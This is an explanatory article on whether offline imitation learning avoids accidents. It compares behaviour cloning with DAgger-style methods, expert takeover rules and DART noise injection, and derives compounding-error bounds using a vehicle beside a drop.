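# Is offline imitation learning safer? The argument from not executing an unfinished policy, and its limits

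## Learning from recorded behaviour without acting

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person at a steering wheel or joystick, or a controller that already does the job competently. In offline imitation learning, the program has only a fixed set of recordings. It takes no actions during training, and nobody consults the expert again. Engineers often use imitation learning when letting a machine learn by trial and error would be dangerous. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists this as one of its standard uses, along with tasks for which a score is hard to write down. This use can lead people to believe that offline imitation is the safe way to train a machine. Whether they are right depends largely on what "safe" covers and which stage of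 the machine's development or use it refers to.

### States, actions and a road beside a drop

Imitation learning borrows its terms from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent is in a state, a description of its current situation (such as its position and speed, or the raw pixels of a camera image). The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. A policy is the rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s under that policy. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in one run of the task.

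A run is also scored with two numbers, a reward and a cost. The reward comes with each step and measures progress at the task, as the designer defines it. The cost measures harm. Some designers subtract the cost from the reward to get a single score, but then a fast run with an accident can score the same as a slow run without one, so it is better to keep the two separate.

In a simple example, a vehicle drives for 100 steps (T = 100) along a road with a drop on the right-hand side. The state is the vehicle's distance from the middle of the lane and the bend of the road just ahead, and the actions are to steer left, go straight or steer right. The reward at each step is the distance gained along the road. The cost is 1 if the vehicle goes over the edge, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. Fifty recorded drives by an expert give 5,000 state-action pairs. The expert always keeps to the middle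 of the lane, so the distance from the middle is zero in every pair.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which turns the recordings into an ordinary problem of supervised learning, the kind of problem in which a program learns to predict a label from an input. The state is the input and the expert's action is the label. First the engineer cuts the recorded drives into separate pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (s_M, a_M) and sets aside the order in which they came. Next comes a policy π_θ whose behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers θ, in practice nearly always the weights of a neural network. Training then looks for the weights under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable:

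$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The sum is the log-likelihood of the recordings. If the pairs were independent, the probability of the whole set of actions would be the product of the individual probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, which is easier to handle. A pair in which the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99 contributes about −0.01. At a probability of 0.5 the contribution is −0.69, and at 0.01 it is −4.6, so the objective penalises the policy most for giving the expert's action a very low probability. The training program works through the data in small batches, adjusting θ each time in the direction that raises the sum. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, a common substitute is to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam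 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, presents the same idea as a loss to minimise, with the history of observations and the task instruction in place of the single state.

The objective contains no reward and no model of how the vehicle responds to steering. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) counts this as a defining feature of the method, and it is a practical advantage, since anyone with a set of recordings can start at once. But the assumption of independence deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Santana grants that it ignores the dependence of one step on the next. This would be harmless in image recognition, where mislabelling one photograph does not change the next, but a steering error changes the vehicle's next state.

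The log-likelihood also can't distinguish between policies that differ only in situations missing from the recordings. Suppose that two policies give the same probabilities everywhere in the middle of the lane, but half a metre to the right of it one steers back and the other steers towards the drop. Their log-likelihoods are exactly equal, because no recorded pair lies half a metre to the right. Which one training produces depends on how the network happens to extend its predictions beyond the data.

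### Who acts during training

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, divides the methods that learn from recorded states and actions by algorithm, into behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation. For a question about accidents, it is more useful to divide methods by who acts and who answers questions during training, which gives three families.

As defined earlier, an offline imitation learner has no access to the environment and cannot query an expert. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes behaviour cloning as the typical way to solve this problem.

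In interactive imitation learning, the learner acts for at least part of the time, and the expert supplies the right action for the states that result. DAgger is the best-known method of this kind. Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways of arranging the exchange: the algorithm may query the expert for labels, the robot may signal for help, or a human supervisor may take over the controls. The benefit, according to *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), is that the data then include runs in which the expert has to recover from a bad position. The drawback, on the road beside the drop, is that the expert shows how to bring the vehicle back only after a half-trained policy has actually let it drift to the right.

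Adversarial imitation doesn't need the expert's labels, but the learner still has to act. In its best-known form, generative adversarial imitation learning, a second network called the discriminator receives pairs of a state and an action, some from the expert's recordings and some from the learner's own runs, and estimates the probability D that each pair came from the expert. The learner then receives a reward of −ln(1 − D) for each pair. A pair with D = 0.9 gives a reward of 2.3, and one with D = 0.3 gives 0.36. Training alternates between the two networks until, ideally, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner's runs from the expert's. *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes the aim as bringing the learner's whole distribution of states and actions close to the expert's, whereas cloning fits only the actions at the expert's states. A vehicle half a metre to the right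 would receive little reward because the expert's recordings contain nothing like it, and the learner would come to avoid that position only after having been there.

All of this requires many runs with unfinished policies, and Santana calls such trial and error "potentially risky on physical systems". Inverse reinforcement learning first estimates the reward that the expert seems to pursue and then trains a policy on it, and this second stage normally requires such runs too. Both methods can work from a fixed set of demonstrations, which causes confusion, because a method is offline only if the learner also does not act in the environment during training.

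Offline reinforcement learning does meet that condition, and it is the method most similar to offline imitation. It also learns from a fixed log, but the log records the reward that followed each action, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible rather than to match whoever produced the log. This difference matters when the recorded behaviour is mixed. If some of the drivers overshoot their turns, a clone reproduces the overshooting in proportion to how often it occurs, while an offline reinforcement learner can use the lower rewards to avoid it. It can also learn something from failures, which a clone would copy. But it cannot find out about actions that nobody tried. Gao and colleagues describe one popular remedy, a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions outside the dataset, and they note that no such technique creates evidence for outcomes that the log lacks.

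| Method | Does the learner act during training? | Does the expert answer questions during training? | Where do rewards come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline imitation | No | No | None needed |
| Interactive imitation | Yes, at least part of the time | Yes | None needed |
| Adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | No | An estimate based on the demonstrations |
| Offline reinforcement learning | No | No | The log |

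Offline imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning both avoid executing an unfinished policy, so any safety gained this way is not an advantage of imitation itself.

### Non-optimal, unsafe and unfamiliar

Optimality and safety are different measures of a policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), defines an optimal policy as one whose value (the total reward expected from a state onwards) is at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. By that standard nearly every policy in use is non-optimal, including most human ones. A driver who weaves gently within the lane gains slightly less distance per step but harms nobody. Where the road bends to the right around the drop, the shortest line runs along the edge, so a policy that is optimal for the reward alone may be unsafe. The expert in the middle of the lane gives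 up some distance on that bend and is therefore non-optimal too. Santana presents behaviour cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally. That seems too strong, since the log-likelihood does not use this assumption. The method copies whatever is in the recordings, good or bad, and the assumption matters only for claiming that the copy is also optimal.

A claim that a method is safe should also specify the period it covers. Gao and colleagues define safety for robots as keeping risks within stated limits "during learning and operation", which are separate periods with separate risks. Training-time safety means that no accidents happen while somebody collects the data and the program fits the policy, and deployment-time safety means that none happen once the finished policy is in control. Safety in training is not direct evidence of safety in deployment. A clone of the road expert can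 have an accident-free training record, because only the expert drives during training, and still go over the edge the first time it drives.

Whether a clone that predicts the expert's actions well will also drive well depends on how the states in the data relate to the states the clone will visit. These differ because the expert's actions helped produce the recorded states, while the clone's own actions will help decide where it goes. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, or covariate shift. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* attributes a clone's poor behaviour after deployment to overfitting to the training set, which is a slightly different problem. Overfitting is failure on fresh examples of the same kind, which here would be new drives by the same expert. A clone could match the expert on a thousand fresh drives and still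 have no sensible action half a metre off centre, because the expert does not go there on those drives either. Low prediction error is therefore weak evidence of good driving. Gao and colleagues cite the robomimic study, which compared six offline algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks and found that low error on validation data did not guarantee success at the task. Distribution shift need not be the whole reason, since the quality of the demonstrations and the length of training also mattered there.

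### ALVINN

This has been known since at least the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) at Carnegie Mellon University, a small neural network that steered a van. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a first version trained on artificial road images, before any training on a human driver. Pomerleau generated 1,200 of these images from many positions and angles, and labelled each with the turn that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. He hoped to train it next on real images recorded while a person drove, but he recognised that the network "must not solely be shown examples of accurate driving" and would also have to learn how to return to the centre after a mistake. The artificial images had included views from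 off the centre line, which a good human driver would rarely provide.

Pomerleau (1991) carried out this plan in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove at about four miles per hour for some five minutes while the network learned to predict the steering from the camera image. The data arrived as a stream rather than a finished set of recordings, but as in offline imitation, the network did not steer while it learned. To add views that the driver's own path did not provide, Pomerleau's software shifted each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 metres. This produced 14 extra views of the road, from up to 1.75 metres off the driver's line. The driver had not given steering labels for these views, so Pomerleau used a rule to produce them, which he states in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural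 Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, where he also rotated the images. Under this rule, the correct steering direction cancels the added displacement and brings the vehicle to the point, a fixed distance ahead, for which the driver was already heading.

The resulting networks drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, on dirt tracks, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time. Neither paper reports a run without the shifted images, so the results show that the system could drive with them but not how badly it would have driven without them. The knowledge of how to recover came entirely from Pomerleau's geometry, not from the driver's behaviour. This works when the engineer knows the camera's position and can calculate the right correction, which is true for a van on a road but not for most tasks.

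Shifted images also failed to cover some unfamiliar situations. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from one side of the road to the other on the way back. When he examined the network, he found that it had only weak detectors for the road itself and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left. The unfamiliar states came from the change of direction, not from the network's own mistakes, and shifting the images sideways could not have supplied them because the ditch stays on the right in every shifted copy.

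## Why not executing an unfinished policy looks safer

While Pomerleau's network learned to steer, a person drove the van, so the network's early mistakes could not put it in a ditch. The usual case for offline imitation generalises from situations like this one. Written out as numbered premises, it runs:

1. A half-trained policy sometimes chooses dangerous actions.
2. Such a choice does harm during training only if the machine carries it out.
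3. With an offline method, the machine carries out only the expert's actions during training.
4. The expert keeps to acceptable states.

It follows that training adds no accidents to the expert's own, which are few. Any accident at the controls must come from an action by the expert or the learner. Premises 2 and 3 rule out accidents caused by the learner, and by premise 4 the expert causes few. Premise 1 is not strictly necessary for the deduction, but it explains why the result matters, since there would be no reason to keep a harmless policy away from the controls.

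People often go on to infer that the finished policy will be safe in deployment. That takes a further premise:

5. A learner that has copied the expert also keeps to the states the expert keeps to.

Premises 1 to 4 don't support this, because they describe only the time before the learner first acts. The clone on the road beside the drop satisfies all four and can still go over the edge on its first drive. The inference to deployment therefore depends entirely on premise 5.

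Whether premise 5 is true depends on what "copied" means. For a perfect copy, there is a short proof. If the learner starts where the expert starts and, in every state the expert visits, takes only actions the expert sometimes takes there, then its first action leads to another state the expert visits. The same reasoning applies to each of the 100 steps of the drive. But the proof requires agreement at every step. If the learner steers right at step 40 where the expert never would, the vehicle may enter a state outside the recordings, and the proof does not cover steps 41 to 100. Training achieves a low average error on recorded pairs, which is much weaker than agreement at every step.

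Several authors state outright that training offline is safe. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) calls behaviour cloning "unsurprisingly perfectly safe", because the learner never chooses an action during training. But the paper counts an algorithm as safe if the expert and learner together earn as much average reward during training as under behaviour cloning, where only the expert acts, so cloning is safe by definition. The cloned policies learned poorly in the same experiments, which the paper attributes to recordings that contained only the expert's normal runs.

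Papers on offline reinforcement learning make the same claim. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes offline algorithms as "inherently safe during training". Its table of methods has one mark for a safety guarantee during training and another for a guarantee after training has converged, and three of its six offline methods have only the training mark. Any method that does not run the machine during training earns that mark. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also says that offline training makes the agent much less likely to meet unsafe states while it learns, but warns that a fixed dataset may not represent what the agent will meet in the real world.

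### Where DAgger gives the learner control

When offline imitation looks safe, it is usually being compared with DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. DAgger has theoretical guarantees about the finished policy, but it obtains them by letting unfinished policies act. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) describes the procedure in a way that makes it easy to see where the danger arises.

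The expert first performs the task alone, and the program trains a policy on the recordings. So far this is plain behaviour cloning. Then comes a new run in which the expert and the learner both propose an action at every step, and a weighted coin decides between them. The machine carries out the expert's action with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β. Whichever of them it carries out, the program stores the state together with the expert's action. At the end of the round, or epoch, the program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, retrains the policy on the whole collection and starts again with a smaller β:

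$$\beta_i = \lambda^i \beta_0, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

In their 2017 experiments, Menda and colleagues used β₀ = 1 and λ = 0.63, so β fell to 0.01 by the tenth epoch. The table applies this schedule to the road beside the drop, where each drive has 100 steps. For the last column, suppose three wrong steering actions in a row are enough to take the vehicle over the edge.

| Epoch | Probability that the expert acts (β) | Learner's expected share of 100 steps | Chance that the learner controls three given steps in a row |
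|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 37 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 60 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 90 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 99 | 97% |

These are not accident probabilities, because the policy should improve from epoch to epoch and will often steer correctly. But the coin flip doesn't depend on the drop. In epoch 1 the learner has seen only the expert's drives, yet it already controls more than a third of the steps, which can include steps where it would steer over the edge.

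*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes a second danger, which premise 1 does not cover because it comes from switching control between the human and the unfinished policy. A human driver whose steering takes effect only at some steps experiences this as lag and tends to overcorrect. Pilots can make an aircraft oscillate in a similar way. Switching back and forth between two policies can cause instability even when each is stable alone. If β is zero, the vehicle never responds to the human's steering, so the human gets no feedback from it and is likely to give worse labels.

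Holding β at 1 would remove both dangers, but it would also turn DAgger back into behaviour cloning. The learner's mistakes bring the vehicle to the states where corrections are worth recording. A lot of later work has tried to still reach those states while preventing the worst mistakes.

### Rules for taking the controls back

Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho proposed an early rule of this kind, SafeDAgger, in 2016. Instead of flipping a coin, it lets the learner act only if its proposed action a_L is close enough to the expert's action a_E, meaning ‖a_L − a_E‖² ≤ τ for a threshold τ that the engineer chooses. Otherwise the expert acts. To avoid asking the expert at every step, the full method trains a second network to predict whether the difference will be too large.

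Menda and colleagues object that no single threshold suits every state. A slight difference in steering may be fatal half a metre from the drop, while a large one may be harmless in the middle of a wide lane. Their method, EnsembleDAgger, therefore adds a second condition. The learner is a group of neural networks (ten in one experiment, five in another) trained on the same recordings. The networks tend to agree where recordings are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so the variance of their proposed actions serves as a measure of uncertainty. The learner may act only if this variance is below a threshold χ and its average action is within τ of the expert's.

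The clearest test used a simulated pendulum, which the expert had to bring to rest. A run counted as a failure if the pendulum left the set of states from which the expert could still recover it. Menda and colleagues repeated a six-epoch experiment 30 times, and the doubt condition alone never produced a failure. SafeDAgger's comparison produced some at both thresholds they tried, and the stricter threshold reduced failures but slowed learning. These failures seem to have occurred because the learner's predictions happened to match the expert's in scattered regions far from any recording, so the comparison let the learner act there.

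The experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six action dimensions, had no count of failures and used reward as a stand-in. The doubt condition again trained better policies for the same loss of reward during training, and applying both conditions together always gave the most cautious result. Here too, much of the evidence concerns reward, and low reward can reflect a slow run rather than an accident.

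In HG-DAgger, the learner drives until a human expert judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then steers back to safety without interruption and presses a button to return control. The program records labels only during these recoveries. The expert has full control while steering, so there is no lag to compensate for. The method also records the disagreement within an ensemble at every takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to set a threshold for warning of risk. In simulation, the collision rate was about 12 times higher when the learner started from positions above this threshold than from positions below it.

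Kelly and colleagues then tested the finished policies on a real car, with a safety driver aboard, which had to weave between simulated parked cars on a simulated two-lane road. The policy from behaviour cloning had one collision and six road departures, DAgger's had one of each, and HG-DAgger's had neither. Kelly and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers because the test used only five arrangements of obstacles. The results also cover only finished policies, so they do not show how many accidents each method causes during training. During training, HG-DAgger depends on the expert's attention and speed, and Kelly and colleagues rule it out for tasks in which the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

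*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of these methods, computes the boundary before the learner acts. It uses the expert's runs to compute a "reach-tube", a sequence of ellipsoids, one for each time step. Each ellipsoid should contain, with a chosen probability (0.8 in the experiments), the states the expert can reach at that step. The expert takes over when the state moves too far from the centre of the tube, for example past 80% of the radius, and gives control back only when the state is well inside again, for example within 50%. The gap between the two thresholds, an idea from an earlier method called LazyDAgger, prevents rapid switching at the boundary.

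In four simulated tasks, TubeDAgger never needed more changes of control than the methods it was compared with before the learner could do the task alone, and it usually needed fewer. On HalfCheetah the average was 84, against 109 for EnsembleDAgger and 536 for LazyDAgger. Lemmel and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the reward stayed the same. The median reward on HalfCheetah was about 9,100, against 10,800 for EnsembleDAgger and 10,200 for LazyDAgger. It was also somewhat lower on a four-legged robot called the ant, though higher on a double pendulum. They also did not count accidents. Fewer changes of control save the expert some work and reduce the trouble that switching causes, but they could also result from a rule that leaves the learner in control for too long.

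EnsembleDAgger and TubeDAgger both treat distance from the expert's recordings as a sign of danger. This requires an assumption beyond premise 4: the expert must keep a margin from unsafe states, so that familiar states are also safe. EnsembleDAgger concedes that some tasks have bottlenecks, where the expert must often pass close to an unsafe state. Suppose every drive on the road includes a narrow stretch right along the edge. Recordings from that stretch are plentiful, so the ensemble agrees and doubt is low. The doubt condition alone would then leave the learner in control at the most dangerous place on the route. SafeDAgger's comparison would still help there, which is a good reason to use both conditions.

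Tightening any of these rules makes training safer, but if they are tight enough, the learner never acts and training becomes behaviour cloning again. Lemmel and colleagues note this about a tube that is too narrow.

### Disturbing the expert instead

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) offers another way to collect corrections without giving the learner control. It adds random disturbances to the expert's actions while the expert demonstrates the task. In driving, for example, the expert steers straight but the disturbance turns the vehicle slightly to the right, and the expert then has to bring it back. The recordings therefore include the correct steering action for a vehicle that is off the centre line. The expert supplies these corrections, which Pomerleau had to calculate from geometry, but the vehicle has to be physically displaced to obtain them.

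The size of the disturbance matters. If it is too small, the expert never visits the states that the learner's errors will lead to, and if it is too large, the demonstrations become difficult or dangerous. DART sets it by imitating the learner's own errors. After a first batch of demonstrations, the program trains a policy π̂ and compares its actions with those of the expert, π*, at the states in the recordings. From the differences it estimates a covariance matrix for the noise in the next batch:

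$$\hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat{\pi}(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat{\pi}(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}\right]$$

For a single steering angle, this is the mean squared difference. If the learner is typically off by two degrees, the next demonstrations receive random errors of about two degrees. The engineer can scale the estimate to match the likely size of the final policy's errors. The expert then records more demonstrations under this noise, and the program retrains on everything collected so far.

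Laskey and colleagues support the idea with a bound. Let J be the learner's total disagreement with the expert over a run, with the disagreement at each step scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then J under the disturbed expert's states differs from J under the learner's own states by at most

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}}$$

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learner's distribution of runs is from the disturbed expert's. With an undisturbed expert who always takes the same action in a given state, one deviation by the learner makes the divergence infinite, because the expert would never produce that run. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability and makes the divergence finite. That is a modest gain on paper, since J can't exceed T anyway and the bound therefore says nothing unless the divergence is below 2. The case for DART has to rest on the experiments.

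The most striking of these experiments used Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with a 376-dimensional state and 17 controls. The expert was a neural network already trained by reinforcement learning. During data collection, DART lowered the expert's total reward by 5%, while the policies DAgger executed earned 80% less reward than the expert. The finished policies performed about equally well, and DART needed a third as much computing time as DAgger. Slightly disturbing the expert seems able to teach the learner much of what it would otherwise learn from its own mistakes.

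Two details of the set-up weaken the comparison as evidence about accidents. First, Laskey and colleagues reported the reward for walking forward but not the number of falls, although a robot that falls over earns little reward. Second, DAgger began with a single demonstration, cut down to 50 state-action pairs, while DART began with 50 demonstrations, so DAgger's first policies were bound to be terrible. If DAgger had also started with 50 demonstrations, the gap during training would probably have been smaller, though it is hard to say by how much.

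DART also did well with human demonstrators. Four people taught a real robot to push objects aside in a cupboard and reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each technique. The robot succeeded in 79% of trials when DART's noise was three times the estimated variance, compared with 49% for behaviour cloning. Doubling that noise reduced success to 72%, perhaps because the disturbances began to interfere with the demonstrations.

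DART leaves premise 3 intact, because the machine never carries out the learner's actions, although the method is not strictly offline if the expert must return for a second batch. It weakens premise 4, because the expert no longer keeps to the states that a competent driver would choose. On the road beside the drop, a disturbance to the right physically moves the car towards the edge. The risk is smaller and better controlled than with DAgger, since a competent person corrects the car at every step, but someone still has to accept it.

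### The expert's own accidents

Premise 4 is doubtful even without added noise. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had 20 contractors spend a total of 160 hours recording about 15,000 runs in a simulated arena. The contractors were supposed to explore thoroughly while avoiding unsafe states, which meant not falling off the side in a version without walls and not touching certain blocks in another. They still committed some violations.

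The recordings were used to train a simulator, not an imitator. A program learned from them to predict what the arena would look like after each action, people judged imagined runs in this simulator, and an agent used the predictions and judgements to collect apples. Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning, and almost none apart from those the contractors caused. Rahtz and colleagues call the safety of the human recordings the bottleneck. They admit that they did not try very hard to reduce the contractors' mistakes, and exploring an unfamiliar arena is harder than doing a routine job, so the contractors' accident rate is weak evidence about professional drivers. But any offline imitation that needs recordings made for the purpose has the same bottleneck, because the learner never acts during training and only the expert can cause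 accidents.

Retraining without any of the runs that contained a violation produced an agent about as safe as before. The agent therefore didn't need to train on accidents to reach that level of safety. But removing those runs from the dataset doesn't undo the accidents that happened while the data was being collected.

The number of extra accidents depends on where the recordings come from. If an engineer uses logs of journeys that people would have made anyway, training adds none. If the engineer sends drivers out specially, every drive adds risk. Suppose a competent driver goes over the edge once in 10,000 drives. The expected number of accidents is then 0.005 for the 50 drives in the road example, which most people would accept, but 100 for a million drives. In both cases there are no accidents beyond the expert's own, but this is reassuring only for the 50 drives.

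### The first real run

Premises 2 and 3 hold for the training algorithm, but an engineer must also decide when to stop training, which saved version to keep and whether the result is good enough to use. The robomimic study showed that low error on held-out recordings does not settle these questions. The direct way to find out how a policy drives is to run it. Menda and colleagues ran the learner unaided after every epoch of their HalfCheetah experiment and averaged its score over 20 runs. These runs took only computing time in a simulator, but on a real machine each would have executed an unfinished policy.

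The car experiment by Kelly and colleagues illustrates how a first test can go. A person was in control throughout behaviour cloning. In testing, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once in roughly a kilometre of driving (estimated from the reported rates), or about one departure every 170 metres. The road was simulated and a safety driver was on board, so the car never crossed a real road edge, but on the road beside the drop, the first departure would have ended the test.

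Not executing the learner during training removes the risk from early runs of the worst policies, in which DAgger lets a learner with hardly any data share the controls. But it also postpones the discovery of whatever is wrong with the final policy. In interactive learning, an expert is present to correct faults as they appear, and each correction improves the next policy. An offline learner's faults appear on its first real run, when there may be no expert at the controls.

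Engineers can reduce the postponed risk as Kelly and colleagues did, by testing away from real hazards with a person ready to take over. They can also test in a simulator, if a faithful one exists. But DAgger could then run its unfinished policies there too without hurting anyone, so the offline method would lose most of its safety advantage in training.

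## How small errors carry the learner away from the expert's states

Premise 5, that a learner that has copied the expert stays in the expert's states, holds for a perfect copy, but no trained network agrees with the expert at every step. The clone's error rate ε is the share of steps on fresh expert drives at which it would have chosen a different action from the expert. Even if ε is 0.001, which most people would consider excellent for a classifier, whether the clone can keep a vehicle in its lane depends on how long the drive is and what the clone does after its first mistake.

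The actions here are discrete, as on the road beside the drop (left, straight on or right), so we can always tell whether two drivers chose the same action.

### From an error rate to a total cost

Suppose that any wrong choice takes the vehicle out of its lane, and that the clone makes one with probability 0.001 at each step. It gets through 100 steps without a mistake with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so it leaves the lane at some point in about 9.5% of drives. If it steers back after one step, it spends about 0.1 steps per drive outside the lane on average. But the recordings contain nothing from outside the lane, so the clone may equally well never return. A first mistake at step t then costs all the T − t + 1 steps that remain, and the average is

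$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\approx 4.9$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this sum as an informal explanation of compounding error. The two clones have the same error rate on the expert's states, yet one spends nearly 50 times as long outside the lane as the other. The gap widens on longer drives:

| Steps in a drive (T) | Drives with at least one mistake | Steps outside the lane if the clone returns at once | Steps outside the lane if it never returns | T²ε |
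|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If a clone returns to its lane immediately after each error, it spends ten times as long outside the lane on a drive ten times as long. If it never returns, lengthening the drive from 10 steps to 100 multiplies its time outside the lane by about 90. Beyond 100 steps, the growth slows only because a vehicle can't spend more than the whole drive outside its lane.

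The last column is a general limit that Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, established. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of a run under policy π. If the learner disagrees with the expert at a share ε of the steps on the expert's own runs, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where π* is the expert. One way to see why is to imagine two identical vehicles, one with the expert at the controls and one with the clone. They start from the same spot and meet the same gusts of wind and the same loose gravel. As long as the clone keeps choosing the expert's action, the two drives are identical and so are their costs. Let e_i be the probability that the clone would choose differently at step i of an expert drive. The probability that the vehicles have parted by step t is then at most e₁ + … + e_t. After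 they part, the clone can cost at most 1 more than the expert at each step, so

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}e_i=\sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,e_i\le T\sum_{i=1}^{T}e_i=T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the vehicle can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps over which that mistake keeps adding to the loss.

If the errors fall evenly over the drive, the true figure is at most about half the limit, because the average first mistake comes midway. The figure comes close to the full limit only if the errors come early. Lecture slides from Harvard give an example in which the clone errs only in the starting state, and the error puts it in a state that the expert never visits and from which the clone never returns. If the error averages 0.001 over 100 steps and all of it is at the start, the clone goes wrong in 10% of runs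 and loses the remaining 99 steps each time, for an average loss of 9.9 steps per run against a limit of 10.

This kind of example has a weakness, which Rajaraman and colleagues noticed in the one Ross and Bagnell used. A single recording contains the right action for every state that matters there, so behaviour cloning would copy the expert perfectly. The example therefore proves that a policy with a low error rate can do this badly, but not that training would ever produce such a policy.

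### Recoverability and DAgger's bound

The second factor of T disappears if mistakes are easy to correct and the learner has learned to correct them. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell arranged this by training a separate policy for each step of the task, on the states that the policies for the earlier steps had led to. This works in theory but requires T consecutive rounds of training. DAgger does it with a single policy. Its guarantee depends on a quantity that later papers call recoverability. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), the preprint of the DAgger paper, defines it as follows.

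Write Q*_k(s, a) for the expected cost of the next k steps if the vehicle takes action a in state s and the expert drives from then on. The recoverability constant u is a number such that

$$Q^*_{T-t+1}(s,a)-Q^*_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*(s))\le u$$

for every action a, every step t and every state s that the learner has some chance of reaching at that step. In other words, u limits what one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always bring the vehicle back into the lane within a step, u is 1. If a wrong turn at the start drops a wheel into a rut from which not even the expert can steer out, u is 100.

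Now let ε be the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

Their proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. At first the expert drives all 100 steps. Then the learner drives step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on until it drives all of them. Each replacement changes who chooses one action, so it adds to the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up the T replacements bounds the total increase by uTε.

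DAgger trains on the learner's own states to make that second error rate small. After a number of rounds proportional to uT (ignoring logarithmic factors), at least one of its policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the lowest average error any single policy in the learner's class could have achieved over all the states the successive policies visited. With u = 1 and an error of 0.001, the main term is 0.1 steps outside the lane, compared with 10 under the offline limit. With u = 100, the main term is also 10, so interaction does not improve the limit.

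This comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε_N may be larger than ε. The learner's states are more varied than the expert's, and a network that predicts well in the middle of the lane may do worse when it must also cover the verge. An engineer can estimate ε from recordings alone, before the clone has ever driven, but has to execute unfinished policies to estimate ε_N.

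Recoverability is a property of the task and the expert, not of the learner. A wide, flat road is recoverable because the expert could steer back from anywhere on it, but this does not help a clone whose training data never shows the expert doing so.

### A bound on accidents

Steps outside the lane are only a stand-in for what matters on the road beside the drop. An accident ends the run, so its total cost is never more than 1, and J(π) becomes the probability of an accident. The pair of imaginary vehicles gives a better result for this kind of cost. On drives where the clone never disagrees with the expert, the two vehicles do exactly the same thing, so the clone has an accident only if the expert has one too. For all other drives, assume the worst and count every one as an accident. They make up at most Tε of the total, and therefore

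$$P(\text{accident, learner})\le P(\text{accident, expert})+T\varepsilon$$

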